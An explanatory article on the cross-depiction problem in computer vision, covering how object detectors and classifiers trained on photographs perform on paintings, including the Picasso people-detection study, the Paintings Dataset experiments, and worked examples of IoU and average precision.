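# Recognizing Objects in Artworks: The Cross-Depiction Problem in Computer Vision

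## What changes between a photograph and an artwork, and how detectors are scored

In computer vision, the cross-depiction problem is the problem of recognizing an object however it is depicted, whether in a photograph, an oil painting, a pencil sketch, a woodcut, or a carving. People do this easily, but systems trained on photographs are far worse at recognizing a horse or a person in paint or ink. This matters in practice because picture archives and the web mix photographs with other kinds of images, and a search that works only on photographs misses the rest. The problem also interests researchers for a theoretical reason, because a system that recognizes horses only in photographs has probably learned something about photographs that has little to do with horses.

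A group at the University of Bath in England set out the problem under this name in two 2015 papers. In *Cross-depiction problem*, Hall, Cai and colleagues (2015) defined it as the recognition and synthesis of objects "whether they are photographed, painted, drawn, etc." They included synthesis, or making pictures, because they think the two abilities are related, since people find it very hard to draw things they cannot recognize. Later papers dropped synthesis. *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations* (Boulton and Hall, 2019) treats cross-depiction as recognition alone. *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* (2021) uses the term for the difficulty that neural networks in particular have in recognizing, for example, a car in a pencil sketch when they could recognize it in a photograph.

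Hall and colleagues use "photograph" for any natural image and "artwork" for every other image, so a road sign and a child's scribble count as artworks alongside a Rembrandt. The convention is convenient, and most of the literature follows something similar. But in *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016) called the split a false dichotomy. They considered photography one style of depiction among many and saw no particular reason to privilege it, though computer vision datasets contain far more photographs than anything else.

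Computer vision divides what people commonly call "recognition" into two tasks. Classification determines whether an image contains an object of a given class. Detection must also locate each instance, usually by placing a rectangular box around it. A classifier can correctly label a painted harbour "boat" from the water and masts, but a detector has to find the edges of every boat, including one half hidden behind the quay. Scores on the two tasks are therefore not comparable, and a system that is good at naming the objects in a painting may still be bad at locating them.

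Boulton and Hall trace the difficulty to two human abilities. People recognize objects across far more variation than computer vision datasets normally contain. They also cope with styles they have never met: they understand figurative art from outside their own culture, and see castles in clouds. Researchers first treated the machine version of the problem as domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one kind of image adjusts to another using some examples of the new kind. More recent work treats it as domain generalization, in which the model gets no examples of the new kind, a harder task that is closer to what people do.

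### How depictions differ

In *Art and Representation* (1997), John Willats separated two aspects of pictorial style, a distinction that Westlake and colleagues adopted for computer vision. Denotational style concerns the marks the artist uses, such as brush strokes or pencil lines. Projective style concerns the geometry that projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat surface. A picture can differ from a photograph in only one of these. For example, a careful ink drawing in linear perspective has the same kind of projection as a photograph but is made of different marks.

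The same object can be depicted with very different marks. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (Cai, Corradi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a train, which is a fuzzy blob in Turner's *Rain, Steam, and Speed*, a few lines in a sketch, and a simplified silhouette on a British road sign. On the surface, these have nothing in common except that people see a train in each. Turner's blob has hardly any edges, so methods that rely on contours fail on it, while the silhouette has no detail except its outline. Texture also changes with the marks, so fur in a photograph becomes bristle tracks in oil or blank paper in a line drawing. This matters a good deal because photo-trained networks rely on texture.

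Cai and colleagues tried to measure this gap using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical statistical distributions and grows as they diverge. It was 0.466 between photographs and artworks of the same fifty object classes, compared with 0.047 to 0.292 between pairs of photograph collections that researchers commonly use to test domain adaptation, such as webcam and digital SLR images.

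A cruder test by Hall and colleagues points the same way. They shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels, reduced the pixel values to four dimensions and compared the average position of each class. In 67% of the comparisons, the same class in two depictions was further apart than two different classes in the same depiction. So a photographed horse tends to be closer to a photographed bicycle than to a painted horse. This is only a tendency, since random comparisons would give the same result about half the time. Detectors also do not work on raw pixels.

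Artists often depart from the camera in how they project a scene onto a flat surface. A camera records linear perspective from a single viewpoint. Artists use this too, but Westlake and colleagues also list orthogonal projection (no shrinking with distance), inverse perspective and a range of ad hoc schemes. Cubism is the extreme case, where one figure may combine views from several sides. Much of this comes from drawing what one knows rather than what one sees. Hall and colleagues point out that children often draw a car with all four wheels, and that beginners in art schools draw hands and feet at their measured proportions even when foreshortening should shrink them. Life-drawing classes exist largely to train students out of this habit. A detector trained on photographs will not have seen a side view of a car with all four wheels visible.

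Westlake and colleagues added pose, which Willats did not consider. They observed that people in artworks take up a wider variety of poses than people in photographs, and that they overlap or run off the edge of the picture at least as often. This is an impression from handling the images, not a count, but Baroque ceiling paintings make it easy to believe.

Hall and colleagues think the arrangement of an object's parts is the property most likely to stay the same when the depiction changes. For example, pieces of food on a plate can be laid out so that they form a smiling face. They argue that nearly all figurative art, from prehistory on and by professionals and children alike, relies on spatial organization for recognition. The claim has limits, which they partly acknowledge. A zebra and a horse have almost the same arrangement of parts but differ in texture, so layout alone cannot separate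 them. Cubist painters also changed the arrangement of parts.

Artists also depict different things than photographers do. They often draw people, whereas Cai and colleagues had trouble finding artworks that showed headphones or beer mugs, and those they found came in few styles. A class list that suits photographs therefore suits art badly, and a dataset of artworks tends to contain many people and few household objects. Many of these differences occur together. A cubist portrait differs from a photograph in its marks, projection and arrangement, so we cannot tell from a detector's failure alone which difference caused it.

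### The families of detectors

Experiments on art have used six broad kinds of detector, which follow one another roughly in historical order.

The oldest of these methods uses gradient templates. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, computed how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and in what direction. Their method groups the pixels in each small cell into a histogram of nine directions, giving sharper changes more weight. It then evens out contrast within blocks of neighbouring cells, and a classifier learns which pattern of histograms belongs to a standing person. To detect people, it slides this template over the image at many sizes and records a score at each position. Histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG, discard colour and keep the direction of edges, which sounds promising for drawings, but a single rigid template works poorly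 on unusual poses.

The deformable part model (DPM) loosens the template. It has a coarse "root" filter for the whole object and several finer filters for parts (eight in the Bath experiments), all of them working on HOG features. Each part has an ideal position relative to the root and pays a cost for straying from it:

score = root filter response + sum over parts of (part filter response − displacement cost)

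For each part, the program picks the position that makes the bracket largest. Suppose a head filter responds with 2.0 at a spot far from where the head should be, where the penalty is 0.9, and with 1.8 at a nearer spot, where the penalty is 0.3. The program picks the nearer spot, which scores 1.5 against 1.1. The model thus allows a tilted head but penalizes one at the waist. It links each part only to the root, in a star shape, so it does not check the parts against one another.

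Region-based CNNs replaced hand-designed features with learned ones. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes an image through many layers of small filters whose weights it learns from examples. In the original version, R-CNN, as Cai and colleagues describe it, a separate program proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. The CNN turns each region into a list of numbers, and a classifier for each class scores that list. The later Fast R-CNN runs the early layers once over the whole image. It then divides each proposed region into a coarse grid and keeps the strongest response in each cell, which preserves some of the layout. The network itself outputs a class score and a corrected box. Because images with labelled boxes are too scarce to train a large CNN from scratch, the network is usually pre-trained on a very large set of labelled photographs and then fine-tuned on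 the task. Even a detector fine-tuned on paintings therefore starts with features learned from photographs.

One-pass detectors skip region proposals. In YOLO ("You Only Look Once", 2015), a single CNN divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and class probabilities for all grid cells at once. Westlake and colleagues described it in 2016 as faster but less accurate than its rivals on photographic benchmarks. Each prediction can use the entire picture, including context that is unavailable to a detector confined to one region.

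Detection transformers, introduced in 2020, use attention, which lets every location in the image exchange information with every other. The network has a fixed set of learned "queries", a hundred in the original design, and each query outputs either one box with a class or "no object". Training matches queries to true boxes one to one, so two queries cannot both be counted as correct for the same person, and the detector needs no separate step to delete duplicate boxes.

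Open-vocabulary detectors build on image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Such a model has one network for images and one for text, each of which outputs a vector. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned web images moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The trained model can then classify images without further training. A user writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a painting of a horse" and "a painting of a dog", and chooses the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model receives no labelled examples for the task.

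An open-vocabulary detector applies the same comparison to regions. It produces a vector for each candidate box, rather than a fixed list of class scores, and compares it with the vector of whatever words the user types. It can therefore look for classes that had no labelled boxes in its training data. "Zero-shot" here means that nobody trained the model on the task's labels. The model may still have been trained on paintings, because the captioned images on the web include a great many of them.

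### From overlap to average precision

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box is correct. The standard rule uses overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an overlap of 1, and boxes that do not touch have 0. Suppose the true box around a painted woman is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. The detector's box has the same width and also starts at her head, but it is only 116 pixels tall and ends below her hip. The boxes share 11,600 pixels and together cover 20,000, so the overlap is 0.58.

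The usual overlap cut-off is 0.5. Westlake and colleagues class a box with an overlap from 0.1 up to 0.5 as poor localization, meaning the detector found a person but drew the box badly. Below 0.1, they count the detector as having mistaken background for a person. A second box on the same person is also an error, however well placed.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the true objects that it found. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and raising the minimum score for keeping a box usually raises precision and lowers recall. The F-measure combines the two into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. It suits cases where detections aren't ranked by confidence, such as when human volunteers mark the figures in a painting.

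Average precision (AP) uses the whole ranking of boxes, from most to least confident. To compute it, one goes down the list, notes the precision each time recall rises, and averages these values over all levels of recall, counting missed objects as zero. For example, a painting contains four people, and a detector returns four boxes.

| Box, in order of confidence | What it covers | Overlap | Correct at 0.50? | Correct at 0.75? |
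|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First person | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Second person | 0.72 | Yes | No |
| 3 | A horse | 0 | No | No |
| 4 | Third person, legs cut off | 0.58 | Yes | No |

The detector misses the fourth person. At a cut-off of 0.50 three of the four boxes are correct, so precision, recall and F-measure all equal 0.75. For AP, the first correct box arrives at a precision of 1, the second also at 1, and the third at 3/4, because the horse came before it. The AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. This is AP50, the AP at 50% overlap. (Evaluation programs sample the curve at fixed levels of recall, which can shift the result slightly.)

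AP50:95 is the mean AP at ten cut-offs, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. At 0.50 and 0.55 the AP stays at 0.69. From 0.60 to 0.70 only the first two boxes count, and the AP falls to 0.50. From 0.75 to 0.90 only the first box counts, and the AP is 0.25. At 0.95 no box counts, and the AP is 0. The mean is 0.39. On the usual scale of 100, the same four boxes therefore score 69 on AP50 and 39 on AP50:95, so results reported in different measures cannot be compared directly.

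AP50:95, the stricter measure, rewards tight boxes. If the three correct boxes had overlaps of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.91, AP50 would not change, but AP50:95 would rise to 62. It is debatable whether tightness should count for so much in art. In a cubist portrait it can be unclear where the figure ends, and the true boxes for one set of Picasso paintings are the median of boxes drawn by several people. At an overlap of 0.9, the test partly measures how well a detector matches the annotators' habits.

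Mean AP, or mAP, is the average of the AP values for each class. In classification and image search, the same calculation applies to a ranked list of images rather than boxes. Some work on searching paintings instead reports precision at *k*, the share of the first *k* results that contain the object.

### What a drop in score can mean

The simplest way to express how much a detector suffers on art is the relative drop:

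relative drop = (score on photographs − score on artworks) / score on photographs

A detector that goes from 60 AP on photographs to 42 on artworks has a relative drop of 30%. One that goes from 20 to 16 has a relative drop of only 20%, but is still much worse on art. The relative drop also depends on the AP measure. If the tight boxes above came from a photograph and the loose ones from a painting of the same scene, the drop would be zero under AP50 and 37% under AP50:95.

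A detector's scores on photographs and artworks are hard to compare because the images differ in more than depiction. The artworks may show smaller figures or bigger crowds, or cover classes that are harder in any medium. Cai and colleagues ran into this problem with two artwork datasets. On the first, the deformable part model reached a mean AP between 73 and 84, depending on the training images. They had collected these artworks by searching the web for phrases like "horse cartoon" and keeping images where the object filled a reasonable area. On the second, which shows people in 43 styles, the same kind of detector scored an AP of 32. The second dataset has a wider range of styles and poses, which is a matter of depiction, but it also differs in its classes and in how its makers selected the images. The two scores alone are not enough to tell how much each difference contributed. The choice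 of images affects scores on photographs too. In 2005, Dalal and Triggs separated people from background almost perfectly on an existing set of pedestrian pictures, so they released a harder one.

A useful control is a detector of the same design, trained on artworks and scored on the same artwork test set. Suppose the photo-trained detector scores 60 on photographs and 30 on paintings, while the painting-trained one scores 40 on the paintings. Then 10 of the 30 lost points are due to the switch from photographs to paintings between training and test. The other 20 are lost even without that switch, probably because the paintings are harder or because the training set of paintings is too small or too varied to learn from. Studies that lack such a control can use effective robustness, which measures how far a model's score on unusual images exceeds the score predicted from its performance on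 ordinary photographs. This corrects for the detector's general quality, but if every detector does badly on a test set for reasons unrelated to art, the low scores will still look like a failure to cope with art.

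## People in Picasso's paintings: five detectors and eighteen human raters

Cubist painters broke the body into medium-sized pieces that may be out of their natural order, yet viewers can usually still find the person. *Detecting People in Cubist Art* (Ginosar, Haas and colleagues, 2014), from the University of California, Berkeley, compared eighteen people with four detectors trained on photographs at finding human figures in the same paintings by Picasso. The researchers expected detectors that look for parts to do best, because a face or a shoulder can stay intact in a cubist painting when the whole body does not.

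### The paintings and the raters

The test set contains 218 Picasso paintings whose titles indicate that they depict people. They range from figurative portraits to figures that are little more than distorted parts. The set is therefore broader than cubism, although the Berkeley group calls it cubist throughout.

The paintings had no boxes marking the figures, so eighteen raters drew the boxes. Sixteen were undergraduates at Berkeley, and seventeen were men. Each received $15 for an hour's work and annotated 146 paintings chosen at random. The paper reports that 14 or 15 people annotated each painting, but eighteen people at 146 paintings each gives an average of only 12 per painting.

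To turn these boxes into a ground truth, the group used k-means clustering to gather the boxes that seemed to belong to the same figure, then took the median position of each corner. The median keeps one careless rater from moving the box far. If five people put the left edge at 10, 12, 12, 15 and 60 pixels, the median is 12, while the mean is about 22. The grouping is the weaker step, since k-means requires the number of figures in advance, and people may disagree about that number in a badly fragmented painting.

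The raters also judged how lifelike the figures in each painting were, from 1 ("very lifelike") to 5 ("not at all lifelike"). Each painting's level of abstraction is its average rating, rounded to a whole number. *Seated Woman* (1921) is at level 1 and *Nude and Still Life* (1931) is at level 5.

The group scored each rater by comparing that person's boxes with a ground truth made from everyone else's. An earlier draft by Ginosar and colleagues reports mean scores of 0.804 for precision, 0.860 for recall and 0.829 for F-measure. Most raters scored around 0.9, but a few scored near 0.6. The low scorers did as badly on lifelike paintings as on abstract ones, which suggests that they misunderstood the instructions. The mean F-measure for raters who understood them is therefore probably somewhat higher than 0.829.

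The authors acknowledge that these numbers measure agreement among the raters. A detector would lose points for finding a figure that most of the raters had missed.

### The scores on photographs and on Picasso

The previous section covered three of the four original detectors: the gradient template of Dalal and Triggs, the deformable part model, and R-CNN. The fourth, Poselets, also looks for parts and uses gradient histograms, but it learns its parts from human annotations of the body. These parts, called poselets, need not be limbs or heads. For example, one that works well for detecting people covers half of a frontal face and the left shoulder.

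Ginosar and colleagues trained all four on photographs of people from the 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC, a yearly benchmark of photographs with boxes around objects of twenty classes. They left paintings out of the training so that the detectors would have no advantage over the raters. A box counted as correct at 50% overlap.

A year later, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, tested their new one-pass detector, YOLO, on the same paintings. They compared each detector's results on the paintings with its AP for the class "person" on VOC 2007 photographs.

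| Detector | AP on VOC 2007 photographs | AP on Picasso | Relative drop | Best F-measure on Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 59.2 | 53.3 | 10% | 0.590 |
| R-CNN | 54.2 | 10.4 | 81% | 0.226 |
| Deformable part model | 43.2 | 37.8 | 12.5% | 0.458 |
| Poselets | 36.5 | 17.8 | 51% | 0.271 |
| Gradient template | not given | 1.9 | unknown | 0.051 |
| Human raters | – | – | – | 0.829 |

The scores of R-CNN and the template fell sharply. The deformable part model lost the least of the four original detectors, but Poselets, which is also part-based, lost about half its score. YOLO, which has no explicit parts, lost even less than the deformable part model and started from a higher score. So whether a detector was part-based did not determine how well it coped with the paintings.

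The detectors' training sets differ between the columns. For the photograph column, every detector trained on VOC 2007 only. For Picasso, YOLO trained on VOC 2012. Redmon and colleagues say the other four detectors did too, but those four detectors' scores are identical to the Berkeley group's, which came from training on VOC 2010. The later releases contain more photographs, so the detectors had more training examples for the Picasso test, which makes the drops look smaller than they are by an unknown amount. Ginosar and colleagues provide a fairer comparison for the part model, which scored 41 on the VOC 2010 photographs. Its drop from that score to its Picasso score is about 8%.

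The detectors' F-measures are optimistic because the Berkeley group chose each detector's confidence cut-off to maximize its F-measure on the paintings, which a user could not do without already having the answers. Even so, the best of their four detectors scored 0.458, compared with 0.829 for the human raters. YOLO later scored 0.590.

The group also reports that the detectors reached a recall of up to 0.8 when enough boxes were accepted. The detectors therefore differ less in whether they can find the figures than in how many false boxes they rank above the correct ones. The template is the extreme case, since at its best cut-off it found almost half the figures but had a precision of 0.027, or about 36 false boxes for every correct one.

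### Why a portrait is an easy target

Ginosar and colleagues warn that their test set is heavily biased compared with the photographs. Picasso's figures mostly face the viewer, and the torso takes up most of the canvas. A program that ignored the picture and always returned the edges of the canvas would be right on every painting where one figure fills more than half the canvas. If a portrait is 100 units high and 80 wide, and the figure's true box is 80 high and 70 wide, the box covers 5,600 of the 8,000 square units. The program's overlap would be 0.70, which is above the cut-off. Neither group scored such a program, and without that baseline it is hard to say how much recognition an AP of 38 or 53 requires.

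Every painting in the Picasso set also contains a person, while many PASCAL photographs do not. Any box a person detector draws on a photograph without people is false and lowers its precision.

Both biases make people easier to detect in the paintings than in the photographs, for reasons unrelated to style. The small drops in performance for YOLO and the deformable part model therefore probably understate the effect of style. The finding of a large drop for R-CNN is more secure, because it occurred despite these advantages.

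### How each design could produce its score

The template's failure is the easiest to explain because its pattern is rigid. In photographs, people's heads are usually above their shoulders and their shoulders above their chests, and the template can match a painted figure only if the painter kept this arrangement. Ginosar and colleagues found that the template broke down abruptly once the paintings went beyond the most lifelike level. It is still unclear how much of its low score is due to Picasso's style, since there is no score on photographs to compare it with.

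The Berkeley group found that the parts the deformable part model had learned from photographs included pieces smaller than a face, at three different scales. In one painting, Picasso split a face into two viewpoints. The model found one of the two, so its box around the person was off to one side. This is easier than reassembling a scattered body, because it required only one piece of face that still looked like a photograph of a face and a scoring rule loose enough to count a shifted box as correct.

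Poselets could use intact pieces in the same way. In *Girl Before a Mirror* (1932), one poselet correctly responded to a downward-turned face in profile, as it did in the training photographs. Another responded as if it had found the back, shoulders and head of a person facing away, which put a false box in the middle of the painting. The authors do not explain why Poselets scored less than half as much as the deformable part model. One possibility is that a poselet such as half a face plus a shoulder covers more of the body, and all of that area has to be arranged as it would be in a photograph. Cubist painters break up such arrangements but may leave a fragment of a face intact.

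R-CNN's result is the most surprising, since it was the best of the four on photographs. Redmon and colleagues blame Selective Search, the program that proposes regions for R-CNN to classify. It is tuned for photographs, and R-CNN cannot detect a figure that lies in none of the proposed regions. But Westlake and colleagues later measured Selective Search on the Picasso paintings and found a recall of 99%. High recall is easy with about 2,000 proposals and large figures, and some of the matching regions may have been poor fits. Still, R-CNN nearly always had a usable region to score, so most of its failure must come from how it scored the regions.

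Ginosar and colleagues suspected that R-CNN's network had overfitted to photographs. They also considered R-CNN's lack of explicit parts, but gave this less weight because a network's filters can act as parts and its pooling steps allow them to move. Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because YOLO's network also learned its features from ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, and then trained on PASCAL photographs.

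Westlake and colleagues tested Fast R-CNN on the same paintings, and their results help to separate these explanations. They fine-tuned three networks pre-trained on ImageNet, separately on VOC 2007 photographs and on People-Art, their own collection of paintings, cartoons and photographs.

| Network in Fast R-CNN | AP on Picasso, tuned on photographs | AP on Picasso, tuned on People-Art |
|---|---|---|
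| CaffeNet (smallest) | 29 | 45 |
| VGG1024 | 37 | 44 |
| VGG16 (largest) | 33 | 44 |

Tuning on art raised scores by 7 to 16 points, so the photographic training did hurt performance. However, People-Art includes some of Picasso's cubist work, so these networks had probably already been trained on examples of the style. After tuning on art, the small CaffeNet scored one point higher than the larger networks. Westlake and colleagues took this as a hint that the larger networks were overfitting to less abstract art, but a one-point difference on 218 paintings is too small to support that.

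Among the detectors tuned only on photographs, Fast R-CNN scored 29 to 37, about three times R-CNN's 10.4, although both use the same kind of region proposals. YOLO scored 53. R-CNN classifies each region separately, Fast R-CNN computes shared features over the whole image, and YOLO predicts from the whole image at once. The scores therefore rise with the amount of surrounding picture available to the classifier, which makes sense if a cubist face is easier to identify as part of a figure on a canvas than as an isolated patch. This evidence is only suggestive, because the three detectors also differ in their networks, training procedures and training photographs.

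YOLO divides a picture into a 7 by 7 grid, and the cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. Each cell proposes two boxes, or 98 for the whole picture, so YOLO has far fewer chances of a false alarm than R-CNN, which uses 2,000 regions. Redmon and colleagues argue that YOLO learns the size and shape of objects and where in a picture they tend to appear. Paintings and photographs differ greatly in their pixels but much less in these respects, so what YOLO has learned from photographs still applies.

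That argument is plausible, but it also suggests why this particular test set would suit YOLO. The detector is known to struggle with small objects in groups and to draw imprecise boxes. Picasso's paintings contain few figures, mostly large, and a small error in a large box hardly changes its overlap with the correct box. A detector that had merely learned to expect a big upright person in the middle of the picture would do well on a collection of portraits. On the more varied People-Art images, YOLO's AP was 45. Redmon and colleagues also say that YOLO has trouble with objects in new or unusual configurations. This may matter less for cubist portraits, because the distortion is mostly inside the figure and the box around it has ordinary proportions.

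### Do part-based detectors fail the way people do?

Ginosar and colleagues plotted the F-measure of people and detectors at each of the five levels of abstraction and found that both did worse as the figures became less lifelike. They report that the part-based detectors followed the human curve most closely, which they take as support for the theory that the human brain recognizes objects by their parts.

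Some of the evidence does fit the idea that detectors relying on intact pieces of a figure should decline gradually, as those pieces gradually disappear. The study also tested a program that learns, without any labels for body parts, which small patches of a photograph distinguish people from everything else. On the paintings, most of its patch detectors responded to pieces of faces, though with many false alarms. All ten of the strongest responses were correct on level 2 paintings, compared with only one of ten at level 5. Earlier work in neuroscience had shown that people also do worse when an image is cut up and its pieces scrambled.

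The comparison of the curves is weaker. The group judged the resemblance by eye and gave no statistic for it. Levels 1 and 2 contain few paintings, and the part model's results there overlap. R-CNN's performance declined too. The template's best F-measure overall was 0.051, so its performance had almost no room to fall after the first level, and its abrupt breakdown is little evidence of whether it fails as people do.

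Another problem is that the same raters supply both the human scores and the ground truth. When they disagree about where a figure is, their scores fall because the scores measure agreement. The median box also becomes less reliable, which lowers any detector's score. Some of the resemblance between the curves would therefore appear even if detectors and people had nothing in common. A fairer test would use only figures whose location is certain, for instance from a preparatory drawing.

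The two part-based detectors also behave differently from each other. Poselets lost about half its photographic score on Picasso and the deformable part model lost an eighth, so "part-based" is too broad a category to support a claim about the brain. YOLO, which was not available to Ginosar and colleagues, outscored both on the full set. Redmon and colleagues did not break down its score by level of abstraction, so it is unknown whether a detector without explicit parts also declines gently as the paintings become more abstract.

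### What people learn from a little practice

Human performance is not fixed either. Ginosar and colleagues mention research suggesting that people get better at recognizing objects in cubist paintings with exposure. In 2010, neuroscientists at the University of Zurich tested this with 24 students who had no formal art education. Shortly before a brain scan, half of them received some information about cubism and practised finding familiar objects in examples. In the scanner, all 24 viewed paintings by Picasso, Braque and Gris, mixed with scrambled images, and pressed a button to report whether they recognized anything.

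After a meaningful title, such as "Vase with flowers", the trained students reported recognizing something in 80% of the paintings and the untrained students in 60%. The trained students were no more likely to report objects in the scrambled images, so they had not simply become more willing to press "yes". They also took longer than the untrained students to answer "no", which the researchers interpret as a more thorough search. The experiment recorded only what the students said they recognized, not whether they were right.

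The detectors were supposed to train only on photographs, so as not to have an unfair advantage, but the human raters had seen much more than photographs. The Berkeley raters were adults who had grown up with cartoons, drawings and road signs, and some had surely seen a Picasso before. The gap between 0.829 and 0.458 therefore reflects differences in both visual systems and experience, and the experiment cannot separate them. Fast R-CNN improved after tuning on People-Art, which suggests that experience accounts for some of the gap.

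### Newer detectors on cubist paintings

As of 2026, researchers do not seem to have published scores for newer detectors on the 218 Picasso paintings. Tests have moved to larger and more varied collections. For example, *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024) reports an AP50:95 of 56 for the open-vocabulary detector GLIP on People-Art, but that score combines cubism with 42 other styles.

The closest thing to an update is *Poses of People in Art* (2023), which introduced a dataset of artworks with annotated figures and reports detection scores by style. TOOD, a newer one-pass detector, reached an AP50 of 83.6 on the cubist images when trained on People-Art. Adding training images from the new dataset raised this to 87.6. Because the paintings are different and the detector was trained on art, these scores do not show how well a current detector trained on photographs would find people in Picasso's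 paintings.

They do help show how hard cubism is. The same detector, trained on People-Art, scored only 46.1 on Baroque paintings, whose figures are far more lifelike. Size explains much of the difference. The Baroque images include small and medium-sized figures, on which the detector's AP50:95 was 0 and 2.4. On large figures alone, it was 44.4 for the Baroque and 51.1 for cubism.

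## Classes learned from photographs and searched for in oil paintings

Most oil paintings in public collections look much more like photographs than Picasso's cubist figures do. To study how much this resemblance helps recognition, Crowley and Zisserman (2014) of the University of Oxford, in *The State of the Art*, trained classifiers on photographs and used them to search Your Paintings, an online collection (later renamed Art UK) of more than 210,000 oil paintings from British galleries. The work was meant to help art historians, who otherwise look for paintings of a given object by hand or from memory.

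Members of the public had tagged 10,000 of these paintings with the objects in them. Crowley and Zisserman searched the tags and titles for the classes of PASCAL VOC and kept the ten with enough examples: aeroplane, bird, boat, chair, cow, dining table, dog, horse, sheep and train. They left out the person class because taggers often did not mention people. The resulting Paintings Dataset has 8,629 paintings, of which they set aside 4,301 for testing. The number of paintings per class ranges from 200 for aeroplanes to 2,143 for boats.

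The labels record which objects a painting contains but not where they are, so the dataset tests classification and its AP scores can't be compared with those on Picasso. The test is easier than a real search because every painting contains at least one of the ten classes. A program has to rank paintings of cows above those of boats and chairs, but it never has to find them in a collection full of portraits.

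### From photographs to a ranked list

To search for cows, the program first turns each training photograph into a long list of numbers. In the 2014 study these were Fisher vectors, which summarize the small gradient patterns in an image. A linear classifier then learns one weight for each number, so that photographs with cows score high and all others score low:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

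Next, the program computes the same kind of list for every painting, applies the weights unchanged, and sorts the paintings by score. For comparison, Crowley and Zisserman also learned weights from the paintings outside the test set and ranked the same test paintings with them.

The mean precision at five was 0.98 with weights learned from paintings and 0.66 with weights learned from 6,547 VOC photographs. With five paintings for each of ten classes, that is a drop from 49 correct out of 50 to 33. Mean AP fell from 59 to 36. The losses varied by class. The top five boat paintings all contained boats, but none of the top five cow paintings contained a cow. Cai and colleagues quote the 0.98 and 0.66 correctly, but they count eleven classes instead of ten and attribute the figures to a patch-matching method that was not used to obtain them.

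### Checking that the details line up

The patch-matching method came afterwards, to improve the top of each list. It re-sorts the first sixty paintings for a class by checking whether each shares several small details, in the same layout, with a photograph.

The program begins by cutting squares out of the object in each training photograph. It describes them with HOG features and keeps the hundred most distinctive. If q is the feature list of a square, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of such lists over the training photographs, the distinctiveness is

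(q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ)

A square scores high when it differs from the average square in ways that are rare among squares. A horse's head scores high, for example, and plain background scores low. The program then slides each square over the painting and records the best match. It does this even when nothing in the painting is similar, so many of the matches are wrong.

To filter them out, the program looks for a single change of size and position that explains as many matches as possible. Suppose the head of a photographed horse, at (100, 80), matches the point (60, 50) in a painting where the horse is half the size. Halving the coordinates of any other point on the horse and adding 10 to each should then give its position in the painting, so a foreleg at (120, 200) should appear at (70, 110). If the best match for the foreleg is in a tree instead, that match does not count. The program tries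 the mapping that each match suggests and keeps the one that fits the most matches. It then refits that mapping, now allowing rotation and shearing, and uses the number of agreeing matches as the painting's new score.

Re-sorting with the patches raised mean precision at five from 0.66 to 0.82. Correct paintings in the top five rose from two to five for dogs and from none to three for cows, but fell from five to two for dining tables. Crowley and Zisserman explain that painters show tables from many angles, with things on top of them and people in front. Re-sorting with a deformable part model worked better than the patches for cows, because a cow usually appears in profile or head-on, but worse for dogs, because a painted dog only has to resemble a photographed one in the face.

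These gains fit Hall and colleagues' view that the arrangement of an object's parts persists across depictions. But the evidence is limited, because the method only re-ranks paintings that the photo-trained classifier already ranked near the top.

### Better features and a smaller gap

*In Search of Art* (Crowley and Zisserman, 2015) replaced Fisher vectors with the output of the second-to-last layer of a CNN trained on ImageNet. Mean AP over all 8,629 paintings rose from 38.1 to 54.8. Increasing the number of training photographs from 6,078 to 10,840 raised mean AP only from 54.4 to 54.8. Training on unchecked results from Google and Bing image searches gave 47.9, and removing the wrong images by hand raised that only to 49.5. Cai and colleagues put this study's success rate at no more than 55%, but that figure is a mean AP across classes, and the AP for boats was 87.

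The 2015 paper has no classifier trained on paintings, so it does not show how much of the shortfall came from training on photographs. *The Art of Detection* (Crowley and Zisserman, 2016) compares training on 6,078 photographs with training on 4,328 paintings for three networks. The test paintings were the same 4,301 as in 2014.

| Features | Mean AP, trained on photographs | Mean AP, trained on paintings | Points lost | Share lost |
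|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (2014) | 36 | 59 | 23 | 39% |
| VGG-M, 8 layers | 52.9 | 67.8 | 14.9 | 22% |
| VD-16, 16 layers | 56.8 | 70.8 | 14.0 | 20% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 62.3 | 75.0 | 12.7 | 17% |

Better features therefore improved results on paintings in general and also narrowed the gap between the photo-trained and painting-trained classifiers. With the best network, the photo-trained classifier fell 37.7 points short of a perfect score. The painting-trained classifier fell 25 points short, so training on photographs accounted for only 12.7 of the 37.7 points.

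The painting-trained scores are not an upper limit, because all three networks had learned their features from ImageNet photographs. Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, later retrained the features too, using a different network. Its mean AP on the Paintings Dataset was 56.0 when they trained only the final classifier on paintings and 64.8 when they fine-tuned the whole network.

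### Small objects in large scenes

Crowley and Zisserman noticed that the whole-image classifier often missed small objects, even in quite naturalistic paintings. British landscapes contain many distant animals, and an aeroplane may be only a speck in the sky.

The networks take an input of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose a landscape is 500 pixels wide and 375 high, with a sheep 20 pixels wide on a far hill. Shrinking the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels leaves the sheep about 14 pixels wide. The network condenses the whole scene into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the sky, grass and trees account for nearly all of it. The classifier was also trained on photographs in which sheep are usually large and close to the camera, so the small sheep adds very little to the score.

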